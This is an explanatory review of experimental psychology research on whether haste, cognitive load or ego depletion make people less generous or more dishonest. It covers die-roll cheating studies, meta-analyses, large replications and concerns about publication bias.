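Tinghög and colleagues also tested cognitive load with 311 Swedish students, who gave in 61.5% of choices under load and 63.1% without it. This result is less precise, and the true difference could be as large as 8 to 10 points in either direction. Instead of a memory task, some of these students watched a silent video while trying to ignore words on the screen, which is closer to ego depletion than to cognitive load.

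A meta-analysis by Fromell and colleagues combined 60 experiments in which 12,574 people could give money to another participant or a charity. The experiments used deadlines, memory tasks, self-control depletion or prompts to be intuitive, and the average effect on giving was d = −0.015 (95% interval −0.070 to 0.041). In a game where about half of the players give, that is a drop of less than one percentage point in the share who give, and a drop of more than about 4 points is unlikely. The separate averages for time pressure (−0.034) and cognitive load (0.021) were also close to zero.

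An average near zero could hide opposite effects in different people. Thirteen of the 60 experiments found a significant effect, when chance alone would produce about three. Eight of the thirteen found less giving and five found more. Fromell and colleagues found little pattern in the results, with no clear difference by the size of the sums, the country or the type of participant. An earlier meta-analysis had found that pressure makes women more generous, but Fromell and colleagues did not find this after adding 32 newer experiments. Pressure may increase generosity when the money starts out with the other person and the player decides how much to take, but the evidence for this depended on the method of analysis. Fromell and colleagues think that most of the conflicting results are false positives.

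### Is a game fair evidence about stopping for a stranger?

Fromell and colleagues found no link between the amount at stake and the effect of pressure, at least within the range that experimenters can afford. This weakens the most obvious objection to these games, which is that sums as small as 40 pence may not tempt players.

A more serious problem is that players in a game have to respond to a moral choice shown on a screen, so they cannot overlook it. Several of the hurried seminary students seem not to have realised that the man in the doorway might need help, and many of the runners who were counting missed a fight beside the path. If pressure works mainly by stopping people from noticing a need, it could make them much less likely to help in the street without affecting what they give in a dictator game.

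Many players may also see nothing wrong with keeping the money. In the experiment by Tinghög and colleagues, people who had time to think kept it in more than half of their choices. If a player doesn't believe she ought to give, keeping the money is not a moral lapse, and there is no norm for pressure to weaken. In public goods games, some players may contribute because they misunderstand the game rather than out of generosity. When asked which contribution would earn them the most and which would earn the group the most, more than half of the players in the British experiment got at least one answer wrong.

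The games are better evidence on the narrower question of whether haste or distraction makes people more selfish once they understand the choice they face. On average, they show almost no such effect. The experiments on practical help are much smaller, and they cannot isolate this effect because the deadline, the mower or the phone call also gave people a reason not to stop. To show that distraction itself reduces helping, an experiment would have to occupy people's minds without giving them another reason not to stop, and record separately who noticed the need and who helped.

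### Does pressure change what people think is right?

In other experiments, people under pressure make moral judgements instead of choosing how to act. Most of these experiments use sacrificial dilemmas, such as whether it is right to push a stranger off a footbridge into the path of a runaway trolley if his body will stop it from killing five workmen. Joshua Greene, who co-wrote the 2012 paper on cooperation, has proposed that people reject such sacrifices through a quick emotional reaction and accept them after deliberation. If he is right, pressure should make people less willing to approve of them.

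Tinghög and colleagues gave participants four of these dilemmas. People approved of the sacrifice 48.6% of the time when they had 35 seconds to read and answer, and 45.3% when they had to wait. They approved 46.0% of the time under cognitive load and 50.7% without it. Neither difference was significant. In the footbridge dilemma, time pressure raised approval from 15% to 25%, the opposite of what Greene predicted.

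The 68 dilemma studies involved 14,003 people and gave an average effect of g = 0.06. The effect was in the direction that Greene predicts but not quite significant (p = 0.057). Its 95% interval runs from 0.00 to 0.12, so any average effect is probably trivial. The effect was no larger for dilemmas with direct physical harm, such as the footbridge, which are supposed to suit the theory best. Studies that had checked that their treatment worked found a significant effect, but of only 0.11. There were also signs of publication bias, so even these small figures may be too high.

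Neither answer to a dilemma is a moral lapse, since people are only saying what they think is right and can cite a norm for either view. The results matter because someone who lapses still accepts the norm they break. If haste easily changed people's moral views, a hurried person who behaved badly might have held a different view at that moment rather than lapsed. The dilemma studies make this less likely. However, they concern killing one person to save several, and a hurried passerby is more likely to face a plainer norm, such as helping someone who is ill.

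## Do people cheat more when they are rushed or have their minds on another task?

People probably do not cheat much more when they are rushed, at least in the dice game that most researchers use to study this. Two small experiments from 2012 suggested that they do, but when other researchers repeated one of them twice with far more people, the deadline made practically no difference. There is less evidence on cognitive load, and it is contradictory. Some researchers found that people lie less while holding letters in memory, and others found that they lie more. The largest of these experiments had 173 participants.

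### How to count liars without catching any

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, designed the die-roll task so that not even the experimenter could catch a liar. Because the roll is private, someone who reports a six may be lying or just lucky. Without this privacy, some people might stay honest only because they fear being caught.

Researchers can still estimate how many people in a group lied, because they know roughly what honest reports would look like. Suppose 30 out of 100 people report a six. Only about 17 of the 100 should have rolled one, so about 13 of the reported sixes are false. These came from the 83 or so people who rolled something else, which means about 16% of that group lied ((0.30 − 1/6) ÷ (5/6) = 0.16).

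This calculation assumes that exactly one person in six rolled a six, but the true number varies by chance. Among 100 honest rolls, the number of sixes falls between 10 and 24 about 95% of the time. If only 10 people rolled a six, then 20 of the other 90 lied (22%), whereas if 24 people rolled one, only 6 of the other 76 lied (8%). Garbarino, Slonim and Villeval (2018), in *A Method to Estimate Mean Lying Rates and Their Full Distribution*, therefore calculate upper and lower bounds for the share of liars as well as a single best estimate.

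The calculation also assumes that every liar claims a six. Some people who roll a one may report a four or a five instead, so many researchers compare the group's average report with 3.5, the average of honest rolls. But people who forget what they rolled and type a number at random will also average 3.5, so random mistakes can make a distracted group look honest, though they can't explain a high average in a rushed group.

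### The case that honesty needs time

Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2012), in *Honesty requires time (and lack of justifications)*, argued that people's first impulse is to lie for money, and that they resist it only when they have time to think and cannot justify the lie to themselves. In an earlier experiment by Shalvi and others, people rolled a die three times and had to report only the first roll. Their reports looked as if they had picked the highest of the three. People who rolled only once lied less. Reporting a five that came up on the wrong roll seems to feel more honest than inventing one.

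In their first experiment, the researchers gave 76 students this excuse. Each student rolled a die three times and was asked to report the first roll, for 10 shekels (about $2.50) per point. The researchers paid only some of the students, chosen at random. One group had 20 seconds to roll and report, and the other had no time limit. After the researchers dropped four students who missed the deadline, the hurried group averaged 4.56 and the unhurried group 3.87. Both groups reported more high numbers than expected from honest reporting. If every student had reported the highest of the three rolls, the expected average would have been 4.96.

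In the second experiment, people could roll only once, which removed the excuse, and the deadline was eight seconds. Two of the 74 students missed it, which again left 72. The hurried group reported an average of 4.38. The unhurried group reported an average of 3.42, about what honest people would report. Shalvi and colleagues concluded that hurried people lie with or without an excuse, while people with time to think lie only if they have one.

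They also checked whether hurried students had forgotten the number. They paid 26 other students for remembering their roll correctly under the same deadlines, and 25 did.

In the second experiment, hurried students who reported higher numbers were in a worse mood afterwards (a correlation of 0.48). If the liars felt bad because they had lied, they presumably still accepted the norm against lying, which would suggest that their lying was a moral lapse. But this was the only clear result among eight such correlations, and it came from 36 people.

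The main results are fragile too. Both differences were only just significant (p was about 0.04 in the first experiment and 0.03 in the second). If the researchers had counted the four students who missed the first deadline, and those students had been honest, the gap between the groups would have shrunk from 0.69 points to roughly 0.6 and probably would not have been significant. With about 36 people in each group, a difference must reach a d of nearly 0.5 to be significant. If hurry has only a small effect on cheating, an experiment of this size can detect it only when chance makes the effect look larger than it is.

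### Two larger repetitions

Van der Cruyssen, D'hondt and colleagues (2020), in *Does Honesty Require Time?*, repeated the second experiment with a preregistered plan and 428 participants. Time pressure did not increase cheating. The correlation between having a deadline and cheating was 0.05 in size, or a d of about 0.1, compared with about 0.57 in the original. The Bayes factor was 16 in favour of no effect.

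However, the researchers had tested many people at once, an important departure from the original procedure. Shalvi and colleagues had put each student in a separate cubicle and considered complete anonymity critical, because hurried people who worry about detection may tell the truth to be safe. In a crowded room, participants might well worry that a neighbour could see the die. Van der Cruyssen and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 297 people in small groups. The correlation was 0.03, and the Bayes factor was nearly 10 in favour of no effect. This answers the objection fairly well, although small groups are not quite the same as cubicles.

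A small increase in cheating under time pressure would fit all three experiments. Each replication is compatible with a d of up to about 0.3, and the original, which had a wide margin of error, with a d from about 0.1 to 1.0. The Bayes factors do not rule out a small effect, because a hypothesis that allows for large effects predicts the data poorly when the true effect is tiny.

Bruno Verschuere, one of the researchers, says in the University of Amsterdam's *Most people remain decent even when under pressure* (2020) that the results are very much in line with the idea that "most people are decent". The comparison between hurried and unhurried people cannot support this by itself, since it would also show no difference if half of each group had cheated. Judging how honest people are requires looking at how far both groups' reports exceed 3.5.

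The three-roll experiment has had less scrutiny. FORRT's online catalogue of replications has an entry for *Honesty Requires Time (and Lack of Justifications)*, but the only replication it lists is the 2020 paper on the one-roll version. The closest study to a replication of the three-roll version is an online experiment by Cheng and colleagues, which also used three rolls and found no significant effect of time pressure on cheating.

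### Could people decide before the clock starts?

A deadline can only change a decision people have not yet made. In the die-roll task, everyone knows from the instructions that a six pays the most, so they can decide to report one before they pick up the die. Foerster, Pfister and colleagues (2013), in *Honesty saves time (and justifications)*, raised this problem soon after the 2012 experiments and varied the time in a different way.

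Foerster and colleagues had people roll an eight-sided die twelve times for up to €2.50 in total. Participants reported half of the rolls immediately. For the other half, they looked at the number but had to shake the cup again before reporting it. In the first six rolls, the 28 people in the analysis reported higher numbers after the delay than when they answered at once. In the last six, after a short break, they did not. Foerster and colleagues concluded that honesty is the quick response and that lying takes time, the reverse of the 2012 conclusion.

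Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2013), in *Honesty requires time*, replied that if their participants had decided in advance, the deadline would have made no difference, yet it did. This was a good answer in 2013, but later replications weaken it because they found no difference. Perhaps hurry doesn't affect honesty, or perhaps many participants had already decided while reading the instructions. The die-roll task can't easily separate these explanations.

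Shalvi and colleagues also objected that the new experiment didn't measure how long participants took to report, and that an extra shake of the cup may distract people or draw their attention to higher numbers they might have rolled. Both points are fair. They then counted the break as time to think and took the lack of lying after it as support for their own view. This argument is less convincing, because people who have already rolled six times differ from beginners in more than the time they have had to think. With only 28 people, the experiment is weak evidence for either side.

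Hausladen and Nikolaychuk (2024), in *Color me honest! Time pressure and (dis)honest behavior*, used a neater way to stop people from preparing a lie. They gave some of their 229 participants an ordinary die and the others a die with a different colour on each side. Participants reported by clicking one of six buttons, and saw what a button paid only when they moved the mouse over it, so people with the coloured die could not know in advance which answer was worth the most. The researchers told the hurried participants they had between 6 and 12 seconds.

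With the ordinary die, hurried people reported higher numbers than unhurried people, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.062). With the coloured die, the researchers found no effect of hurry. They suggest that the ordinary die offers a familiar lie that people can use under pressure. That would explain why Shalvi and colleagues found more cheating, but not why Van der Cruyssen and colleagues found no increase when they also used numbers. The study is weak evidence that hurry matters only when the die is familiar, because each of the four groups had fewer than 60 people and the results were borderline with one die and null with the other.

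The researchers also used the mouse movements to estimate which individuals had lied. They assumed that people first moved to the side they had rolled, and classed those who then clicked a side that paid more as liars. The sides people moved to first were spread evenly over all six, as real rolls would be, which supports the assumption. By this measure, considerably more people were honest than researchers usually infer from the reports alone.

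Results are also mixed in deception games, where a player can gain by sending another person a false message. Shalvi and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Gunia and others in which people lied less when they had time to think. But Capraro reported in 2017 that people were more honest under time pressure.

### Lying with a full memory

Cognitive load avoids part of the timing problem, because the second task can occupy people from the moment they roll until they report. In a 2014 experiment by Van 't Veer, Stel and van Beest, 173 people memorised either two letters or eight and then rolled a die three times. They learned only afterwards that the first roll would determine their pay, at one euro per point. For that roll, people who had memorised two letters reported 4.24 on average, and those who had memorised eight reported 3.60, close to the 3.5 expected from honest reports. The difference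 was significant (d ≈ 0.42), but the groups did not differ significantly on the two unpaid rolls.

*Cognitive load promotes honesty* (Reis, Pfister and Foerster, 2022) tested this result in three preregistered experiments. Each participant rolled a die many times, sometimes with a short string of letters to remember and sometimes with a long one, so the comparison was within participants rather than between two groups. In the first experiment, 40 people each rolled 90 times for one cent per point, with two, five or eight letters in mind. After each roll they had to give one letter from the string, and they were right 95% of the time with two letters and 65% with eight. They reported lower numbers when the strings were longer, although even with eight letters the average was above the 3.5 expected from honest reports.

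But participants received the money for a roll only if they also remembered the letter. A lie about the die therefore paid off 95% of the time with a short string and only 65% with a long one, so people had a financial reason to lie less under load. Van 't Veer and colleagues also made pay depend on the memory task, so their result has the same weakness. Reis and colleagues removed the problem in their second experiment, with 46 people, by basing the bonus on how many letters people remembered overall. People still reported lower rolls when the strings were longer (p = 0.03).

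In the third experiment, 66 people first rolled to earn a bonus, with high numbers paying more, and then rolled to avoid losing it, with high numbers costing more. Having to remember eleven letters rather than five had no overall effect on lying, but people under the heavier load lied less when they could gain money and more when they could lose it. Reis and colleagues had not predicted this reversal, and they point out that an experiment of this size can easily miss a real effect. If each of three experiments has an 80% chance of finding a real effect, all three will find it only about half of the time.

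The reversal may also mean that load changed which numbers came to mind rather than how honest people were. In all three experiments, people reported lower numbers when they had more letters to remember, and in the third they did so whether low numbers cost them money or saved it. Reis and colleagues consider the related possibility that some people stopped rolling and made up numbers that happened to be low. They found that unusually low reporters were no more common under load, and that leaving out the most extreme ones did not change the results. The unpaid rolls in the 2014 experiment also count against the idea, because load did not clearly lower those numbers. It remains possible, however, and researchers could test it by randomly varying, from one roll to the next, whether high or low numbers pay more.

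Wang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Load Increases Self-Serving Cheating*, found the opposite in two studies that used several cheating tasks. People lied more under load in both studies, though in the second this was true only of those who scored low on Honesty-Humility, a personality trait that includes fairness and a lack of greed.

| Experiment | People | Comparison | Lying under higher load |
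|---|---|---|---|
| Van 't Veer and colleagues | 173 | Between groups | Less |
| Reis and colleagues, first | 40 | Same people, different loads | Less |
| Reis and colleagues, second | 46 | Same people, different loads | Less |
| Reis and colleagues, third | 66 | Same people, different loads | No overall difference; less for gains, more for losses |
| Wang and colleagues, first | 90 | Between groups | More |
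| Wang and colleagues, second | 93 | Same people, different loads | More, but only among people low in Honesty-Humility |

### Why do the load experiments disagree?

Researchers on both sides compared separate groups and also compared the same people under different loads, so the type of comparison does not explain the conflict. The link between pay and memory could explain why people lied less in the 2014 experiment and in the first experiment by Reis and colleagues, but not in their second.

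The number of lies people have to tell may matter more. Reporting a single false six takes almost no thought. Someone who lies over 90 rolls and wants to look honest has to mix in some low numbers and keep track of them, which is hard while remembering eight letters. Load could therefore reduce repeated lying without helping people resist a single temptation, such as keeping extra change from a cashier. The 2014 experiment does not fit this explanation well, because its participants had only one paid roll to lie about.

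Personality may also matter. If people under pressure fall back on their habits, load should make honest people more honest and dishonest people less honest. *Intuition or Deliberation?* (2025) gives some support to this. Adolescents in the study could falsely claim to have found all the differences between two pictures. When lying harmed nobody else, quick decisions were associated with more honesty among those with a strong tendency to be honest and less honesty among those with a weak one. Wang and colleagues' result for people low in Honesty-Humility fits the same pattern.

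The three experiments by Reis and colleagues do not show that people lie more under cognitive load. When the researchers excluded the people who lied most and those whose reports were unusually low, load no longer had a significant effect in any of the experiments. They suggest that frequent liars may account for much of the drop in lying under load. If so, the least honest participants lied less under load, whereas Wang and colleagues found that such people lied more.

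Chance may explain a good part of the disagreement. A study of only 90 people that finds a significant effect usually overstates its size. The 2014 result is not much more precise, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.7. The pooled analysis by Köbis and colleagues does not settle the question either, because many of its experiments used depletion instead of memory load. A more decisive experiment would need several hundred people, one paid roll each, and pay that does not depend on remembering the letters.

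## Does the effect on cheating depend on who is harmed, and can the studies be trusted?

Experiments on pressure and cheating might disagree because they differ in who is harmed. According to the social-harm account, deciding quickly makes people more likely to cheat when the victim is abstract, such as a research budget, but not when the victim is a particular person. A 2019 meta-analysis found roughly this pattern, though the statistical evidence for a difference between the two kinds of victim was borderline. A direct test published in 2026 did not find the pattern, but its deadline was mild and its results don't rule out a modest effect. Research on cheating also has a poor record, so no single published result deserves much weight.

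### Where the idea comes from

Pitesa, Thau and Pillutla (2013), in *Cognitive control and socially desirable behavior*, tried to reconcile findings suggesting that people need self-control to behave decently (the Will account) with findings suggesting that decency comes naturally (the Grace account). They argue that people's first impulse is to behave well when an act obviously affects somebody else, and to help themselves otherwise. Weakening self-control should therefore reduce cheating when there is an obvious victim, as the Grace account predicts, and increase it when there is not, as the Will account predicts.

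To test this, they gave some participants a task that demands self-control and then let everyone cheat. As Capraro describes it, people took a test made of visual puzzles and paid themselves according to their score. The money came from a jar, and some participants learned that other people's pay would come from the same jar, so taking too much would leave less for them. Köbis and colleagues give the number of cheats in two of the experiments:

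| Experiment and victim | Cheated after the self-control task | Cheated in the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Second, abstract victim | 22 of 24 (92%) | 21 of 24 (88%) |
| Second, other participants | 6 of 22 (27%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |
| Third, abstract victim | 20 of 26 (77%) | 17 of 26 (65%) |
| Third, other participants | 9 of 26 (35%) | 15 of 26 (58%) |

All four differences are in the predicted direction, but the groups are so small that none is significant by itself. The pattern is a little clearer in how much people cheated. After the self-control task, people cheated by more than the control group when the victim was abstract (0.55 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.73 in the other) and by less when other participants lost out (0.57 and 0.31). Only the 0.73 is clearly different from zero. The victim mattered more than the self-control task. In the control groups, 76% of people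 cheated an abstract victim and 50% cheated other participants.

In a fourth study, Pitesa and colleagues tested the reverse effect: whether resisting an impulse leaves people with less self-control afterwards, as it should if resisting takes effort. They report that behaving well reduced self-control when the act had no obvious impact on anyone, and that behaving selfishly reduced it when the impact was obvious.

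How wrong the act seems could matter as much as who is harmed. Capraro cites an experiment by Yam, Chen and Reynolds in which depletion increased cheating when people did not widely agree that the act was wrong, and reduced it when they did. Most people probably think it worse to take money from another participant than from a budget, so a difference between victims may reflect how strongly people condemn the act. If some people see nothing wrong with overcharging a research budget, their cheating is not a moral lapse.

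### What the 2019 meta-analysis found

Köbis and colleagues pooled 73 experiments with 12,711 participants. The victim was abstract in 57 experiments and concrete, such as another participant, in 16.

With an abstract victim, the treatments meant to promote intuition raised the odds of cheating by 46% (a log odds ratio of 0.38). If 25% of people would cheat without such a treatment, about 33% would with one (95% interval about 29% to 38%). With a concrete victim, the log odds ratio was −0.04, so the share who cheat would go from 25% to 24% (95% interval 18% to 33%).

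A second analysis, of 50 experiments with 6,473 people, measured how much people lied rather than how many did so. The treatments increased lying by 0.26 standard deviations when the victim was abstract. They had no significant effect when the victim was concrete (−0.08), but only five experiments had a concrete victim.

These results support a weaker claim than that of Pitesa and colleagues, who expected people with weakened self-control to cheat a concrete victim less. On average, such cheating barely changed. Köbis and colleagues suggest that a selfish impulse and an impulse not to harm others cancel each other out. In daily life, they expect people to be more likely to dodge a bus fare or fudge a tax return when they decide quickly, because the victim is a company or society as a whole.

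### Does the victim explain the difference?

To support the social-harm account, the effect on cheating must differ between the two kinds of victim. A significant average for one and a non-significant average for the other doesn't establish that difference. When Köbis and colleagues tested the difference itself, the results were borderline, with p = 0.052 in the first analysis and 0.047 in the second.

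The experiments' results also differ far more than chance would produce. The researchers estimate that the effect with an abstract victim ranges from a log odds ratio of −0.86 in some experiments to 1.63 in others. With the same 25% baseline, between 12% and 63% of people would cheat, so the average effect is a poor predictor of cheating in any one situation.

This variation is probably due partly to the mix of treatments. More than twice as many experiments used depletion as used deadlines, so the average doesn't mainly measure the effect of haste. It includes both 2012 experiments on hurried die-rolling, but not the two large replications that later found no effect.

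Another problem is that the experiments with a concrete victim mostly used deception games, while those with an abstract victim mostly used die rolls or self-reported test scores. A player in a deception game has to guess how the other player will react to the message, and may even tell the truth in the hope that the other player won't believe it. An apparent difference between concrete and abstract victims could therefore come from the different tasks. Köbis and colleagues single out the experiments by Pitesa and colleagues as avoiding this problem.

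The pattern was much clearer in the seven most precise experiments, which had about a third of all the participants. In these, the treatments increased cheating of abstract victims (a log odds ratio of 0.45) and reduced cheating of concrete ones (−0.41), a highly significant difference. This is the meta-analysis's best evidence for the account. But all four experiments with a concrete victim come from two papers by Capraro and co-workers on deception games. In the largest, 43% of players lied under time pressure, compared with 56% of those who had to wait.

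Capraro offers another explanation for these four results. The players received the information they could lie about only when the clock started. Those with five seconds had little time to work out which message would pay them more, and Capraro suggests that such people fall back on a habit of honesty. In 2018, Lohse, Simon and Konrad also found more honesty under time pressure when people did not know in advance that they could lie, and concluded that hurried people failed to notice the opportunity. Köbis and colleagues classed the victim in that experiment as abstract, so the social-harm account predicts the opposite result. What people know before the clock starts explains all five experiments better than the social-harm account does.

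### Are weak results missing?

Köbis and colleagues tried to avoid publication bias by asking other researchers for unpublished work, which supplied 30 of the 73 experiments. In the first analysis, published experiments were not clearly more likely than unpublished ones to have significant results. In the second they were, and the odds of publication were 5.3 times as high for a significant result as for a non-significant one.

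As a further check, the researchers added the experiments to the average one at a time, starting with the most precise. If the average rises as they add smaller experiments, small experiments with weak results may be missing. In the second analysis, it rises steadily. The 14 most precise experiments with an abstract victim, which had more than half of the participants in that group, average 0.00, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.08. Adding the smaller experiments raises the average to 0.26.

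Köbis and colleagues find the first analysis more reassuring, because the most precise experiment has a log odds ratio of 0.80 and the final average is only 0.38. But in their figures, the running average drops to 0.13 after six experiments and then rises, with some dips, as smaller experiments are added. The high starting point comes from a few experiments, one of which compared people using their native language with people using a foreign one.

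Their other defence is a p-curve, a chart of the p-values of the significant results. If none of the effects were real, the p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, whereas real effects produce more values near zero. Of the 30 significant results in the first analysis, 13 had a p-value below 0.01, about twice the number expected if there were no effects. This is good evidence that some of the effects are real, but it does not show that pressure increases cheating, because eight of the 30 results showed more honesty. The researchers also estimate the average power of these experiments at only 36%, so an exact repetition would give a significant result about one time in three.

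### A direct test

The best way to answer this question is to vary both the victim and the deadline within one task. Cheng and colleagues did this in the preregistered online experiment with 764 people described earlier. Participants rolled a die three times and reported the first roll. The researchers rigged that roll so that it was never a six, which gave everyone a reason to lie. They also knew what each person had rolled, so they could count cheats directly rather than estimate how many there were.

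In the groups with a concrete victim, participants believed that they were sharing seven yuan with another player, so each extra yuan they claimed would come out of that player's share. The other player did not exist. In the groups with an abstract victim, participants learned that they were not sharing the money with anyone. Each of the four groups had 191 people, and these percentages of them cheated:

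| Victim | 13-second deadline | No time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 30.9% | 29.3% |
| Abstract | 23.0% | 20.4% |

Cheng and colleagues predicted that the deadline would increase cheating when the victim was abstract and reduce it when the victim was concrete. The deadline had no significant effect on cheating (p = 0.54), and its effect did not differ significantly between the two kinds of victim (p = 0.81). They report a Bayes factor of about 4 against the social-harm account.

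This result is stronger evidence against the original claim of a reversal than against the weaker pattern in the meta-analysis. To compare the studies, one can divide the odds ratio for a concrete victim by the odds ratio for an abstract one. A result of 1 means that pressure has the same effect for both victims, and a lower number favours the social-harm account. Cheng and colleagues' data give 0.92 (interval 0.48 to 1.78). The two experiments by Pitesa and colleagues give about 0.33 and 0.22, well below this interval, but the meta-analysis gives 0.66, which is inside it. The new experiment also can't rule out the average effect that Köbis and colleagues found for an abstract victim, an odds ratio of 1.46, because its own odds ratio was 1.17 (interval 0.72 to 1.90).

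The 13-second deadline was also mild, since the group without one took only 14.1 seconds on average. If that group's times followed a bell curve, about four in ten of them finished within 13 seconds anyway. People with the deadline felt only slightly more rushed. Participants also had to answer questions about the rules correctly before they started, which gave them time to decide what to report. The experiment is therefore decent evidence about mild time pressure but weak evidence about anything stronger.

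The victim also did not seem very real to participants. Participants rated how much their performance had harmed another participant's earnings, and the average was 2.92 out of 5 for those with a concrete victim and 2.31 for those with an abstract one. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this contrast was much weaker than the one Pitesa and colleagues produced with a shared jar of money. They add that online participants may have suspected, correctly, that the researchers could see their rolls.

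These weaknesses don't explain why people cheated more when another participant would lose money (30%, compared with 22% for an abstract victim). Cheng and colleagues suggest that sharing a pot made the task feel like a competition, in which it is acceptable to try to win. Alternatively, a lie might have seemed to make the split fairer, because someone who honestly reported a one would get one yuan and leave six for the other player. People who lied for this reason should have tended to report a three or a four instead of a six.

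In an exploratory analysis, among people who said that being moral mattered a great deal to them, those with the deadline cheated more than those without it. The deadline made no clear difference among people who cared less. If this result held up, it would be important for moral lapses, because it fits the idea that haste leads people to break norms they accept. However, it was only just significant (p = 0.046), and it was one of ten interactions in the analysis. Even if none of the effects existed, ten independent tests would produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time.

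### How reliable is research on cheating in general?

The problems extend well beyond the social-harm account. *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research* (Bartoš, 2024) examined 286 test results from 99 articles covered by an earlier meta-analysis of die-roll, coin-flip and number-grid tasks and deception games. Of these results, 69% were statistically significant.

Bartoš used a method called z-curve to estimate how many of the results should have been significant. The method first converts each result into a z-score, the number of standard errors between the estimate and zero, so that a score above 1.96 is significant. Studies with high power produce many scores well above this threshold. In the cheating literature, the scores cluster just above it, and far fewer than expected fall just below it. This pattern appears when researchers run studies with low power and mostly report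 the significant results.

Z-curve uses the distribution of the significant scores to estimate what share of all the tests researchers ran, including unreported ones, came out significant. The estimate is 8% (interval 5% to 19%); if no effect in the field were real, the share would be 5%. The method also estimates that 38% of the significant results (interval 26% to 49%) would be significant again in an exact repetition. Köbis and colleagues estimated a similar 36% for their own set of studies, although the two sets overlap.

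The 8% figure also sets an upper limit on the share of significant results that are false. Suppose researchers run 1,000 tests and 82 are significant. The share of false positives is highest if every real effect produces a significant result, because then only 34 tests need to involve a real effect. The other 966 tests, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, produce about 48 of them, or 59% of the 82 significant results. This limit is very uncertain, with an interval from 22% to 100%.

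Bartoš also looked for articles whose results were too consistent. Chance makes z-scores vary even when every study is sound, so a series of results that all just pass the significance threshold is suspicious. Of the 61 articles with more than one result, 11 failed this check, while about three would be expected to fail by chance alone.

Bartoš chose and coded all of the results alone, and a single coder might favour significant ones. But replacing a random quarter of the results with simulated ones from well-run studies did not change the conclusions much. All of the articles appeared before 2019, so the estimates may be too pessimistic for newer work. The results also cover every kind of hypothesis about dishonesty, so the 38% is not the chance that a particular experiment on time pressure will replicate.

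Bartoš recommends trusting studies with large samples and very small p-values, such as those below 0.001. The 2012 experiments on hurried die-rolling meet neither criterion. The later preregistered die-roll experiments were at least four times as large, and none found that a deadline clearly changed how much people cheated.

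## Is self-control used up by use?

A few minutes of self-control seem to have almost no effect on how well people control themselves afterwards. Half an hour or more of demanding mental work appears to make people somewhat worse at the next task, but this may be ordinary mental fatigue, and nobody has identified a resource that runs out. This matters for research on cheating because many of the experiments that Köbis and colleagues pooled relied on depleting people's self-control.

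### The theory and the radishes

In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, an essay defending the idea, the psychologist Roy Baumeister describes how he arrived at it. While reading research on self-control, he noticed that people's self-control seemed to get worse with continued use. Navy personnel watching sonar screens could not keep up their attention indefinitely, even though missing a submarine might get them killed. People who tried to diet and quit smoking at the same time did badly at both. He concluded that self-control depends on a limited supply of energy that every act of self-control draws on, whatever its purpose. Resisting a biscuit should therefore make it harder to persist with a dull task a few minutes later.

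Researchers test this with a two-task design. Participants do either a demanding or an easy first task, then everyone does the same second task, which also requires self-control but is otherwise unrelated to the first. If people do worse on the second task after the demanding one than after the easy one, researchers call the difference an ego-depletion effect.

The best-known example comes from the 1998 paper in which Baumeister, Ellen Bratslavsky, Mark Muraven and Dianne Tice introduced the theory. They asked 67 students to skip a meal and brought them into a room that smelled of freshly baked chocolate chip cookies. Some students had to eat radishes and resist the cookies and chocolates, while others could eat the sweets. A control group saw no food. The students then tried to trace a geometric figure without lifting the pencil or going over a line twice, an impossible task. Those who had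 eaten radishes gave up after 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 18.9 minutes for those who had eaten sweets and 20.9 for the control group.

The radish and sweets groups differed by nearly two standard deviations, a very large effect for five minutes of resisting cookies. But each group had only about 22 students, and the groups differed in more than self-control. Students who had to eat radishes next to a plate of cookies may have felt they owed the experimenter less effort.

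Baumeister has since revised the theory. Depleted people perform well again for a good enough reward, which they could not do if they had run out of energy. He now thinks that people conserve the energy they have left, much as people with tired muscles can still manage a burst of strength if they are paid.

### The early evidence shrinks

By 2010 there were enough experiments for Martin Hagger and colleagues to combine 198 tests from 83 studies in a meta-analysis. They found an average effect of d = 0.62, with a 95% interval of 0.57 to 0.67, as Arber, Ireland and colleagues (2017) recount in *Ego Depletion in Real-Time*. At that size, the average depleted person does worse than about 73% of the control group.

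Evan Carter and Michael McCullough then asked whether these results were too good to be true. They estimated that the experiments had an average power of 55%, even if the effect was as large as it appeared. About 83 of the 151 tests should therefore have supported the theory, but 104 did, which suggests that researchers had left many disappointing results unpublished.

Small samples make this problem worse. An experiment with about 45 people split between two groups has a 55% chance of detecting a true effect of d = 0.62. It gives a significant result only if the observed difference reaches a d of about 0.6, so the published effects can be large even if the true one is small.

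In 2015 Carter, McCullough and two colleagues published new meta-analyses that added unpublished experiments and left out any with unusual or questionable tasks. To correct for missing results, they extended the trend from imprecise to precise experiments to estimate what a perfectly precise one would find. According to *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task*, only experiments that used standardised tests as the second task still showed a reliable effect. The average effect for all other tasks was indistinguishable from zero.

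This type of correction can lower the estimate too much, because small experiments sometimes find larger effects for a good reason, such as a more laborious and more powerful first task. A later meta-analysis by Junhua Dang, limited to tasks with a clear link to self-control, found an average effect of 0.38, or 0.24 after correction. So the old experiments can't show whether the effect is zero or just much smaller than 0.62, because the answer depends on assumptions about unpublished results.

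### Three large replications with short tasks

In *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*, Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016) avoided these assumptions by running one experiment in 23 laboratories with 2,141 people. Participants watched words appear on a screen for seven and a half minutes. The control group pressed a button for every word with an "e" in it. The depletion group had to hold back from pressing if the "e" was next to a vowel or one letter away from one. Everyone then picked out a target number from a row of three while ignoring misleading cues. The depletion effect was 0.04, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.15.

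The organisers did not use any of the 1998 procedures. Discover Magazine reported that they considered these too elaborate for so many laboratories. Baumeister says that he suggested several procedures and that the organisers rejected them all.

In *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect*, Dang, Barker and colleagues (2021) chose a different pair of tasks because an earlier preregistered experiment had found a d of 0.48 with them. In 12 laboratories, 1,775 people did a Stroop task with 256 colour words. The ink colour differed from the word three times out of four for the depletion group and always matched it for the control group. The second task was an antisaccade task, in which a flash appears on one side of the screen just before a letter appears briefly on the other. People have to resist looking at the flash to identify the letter.

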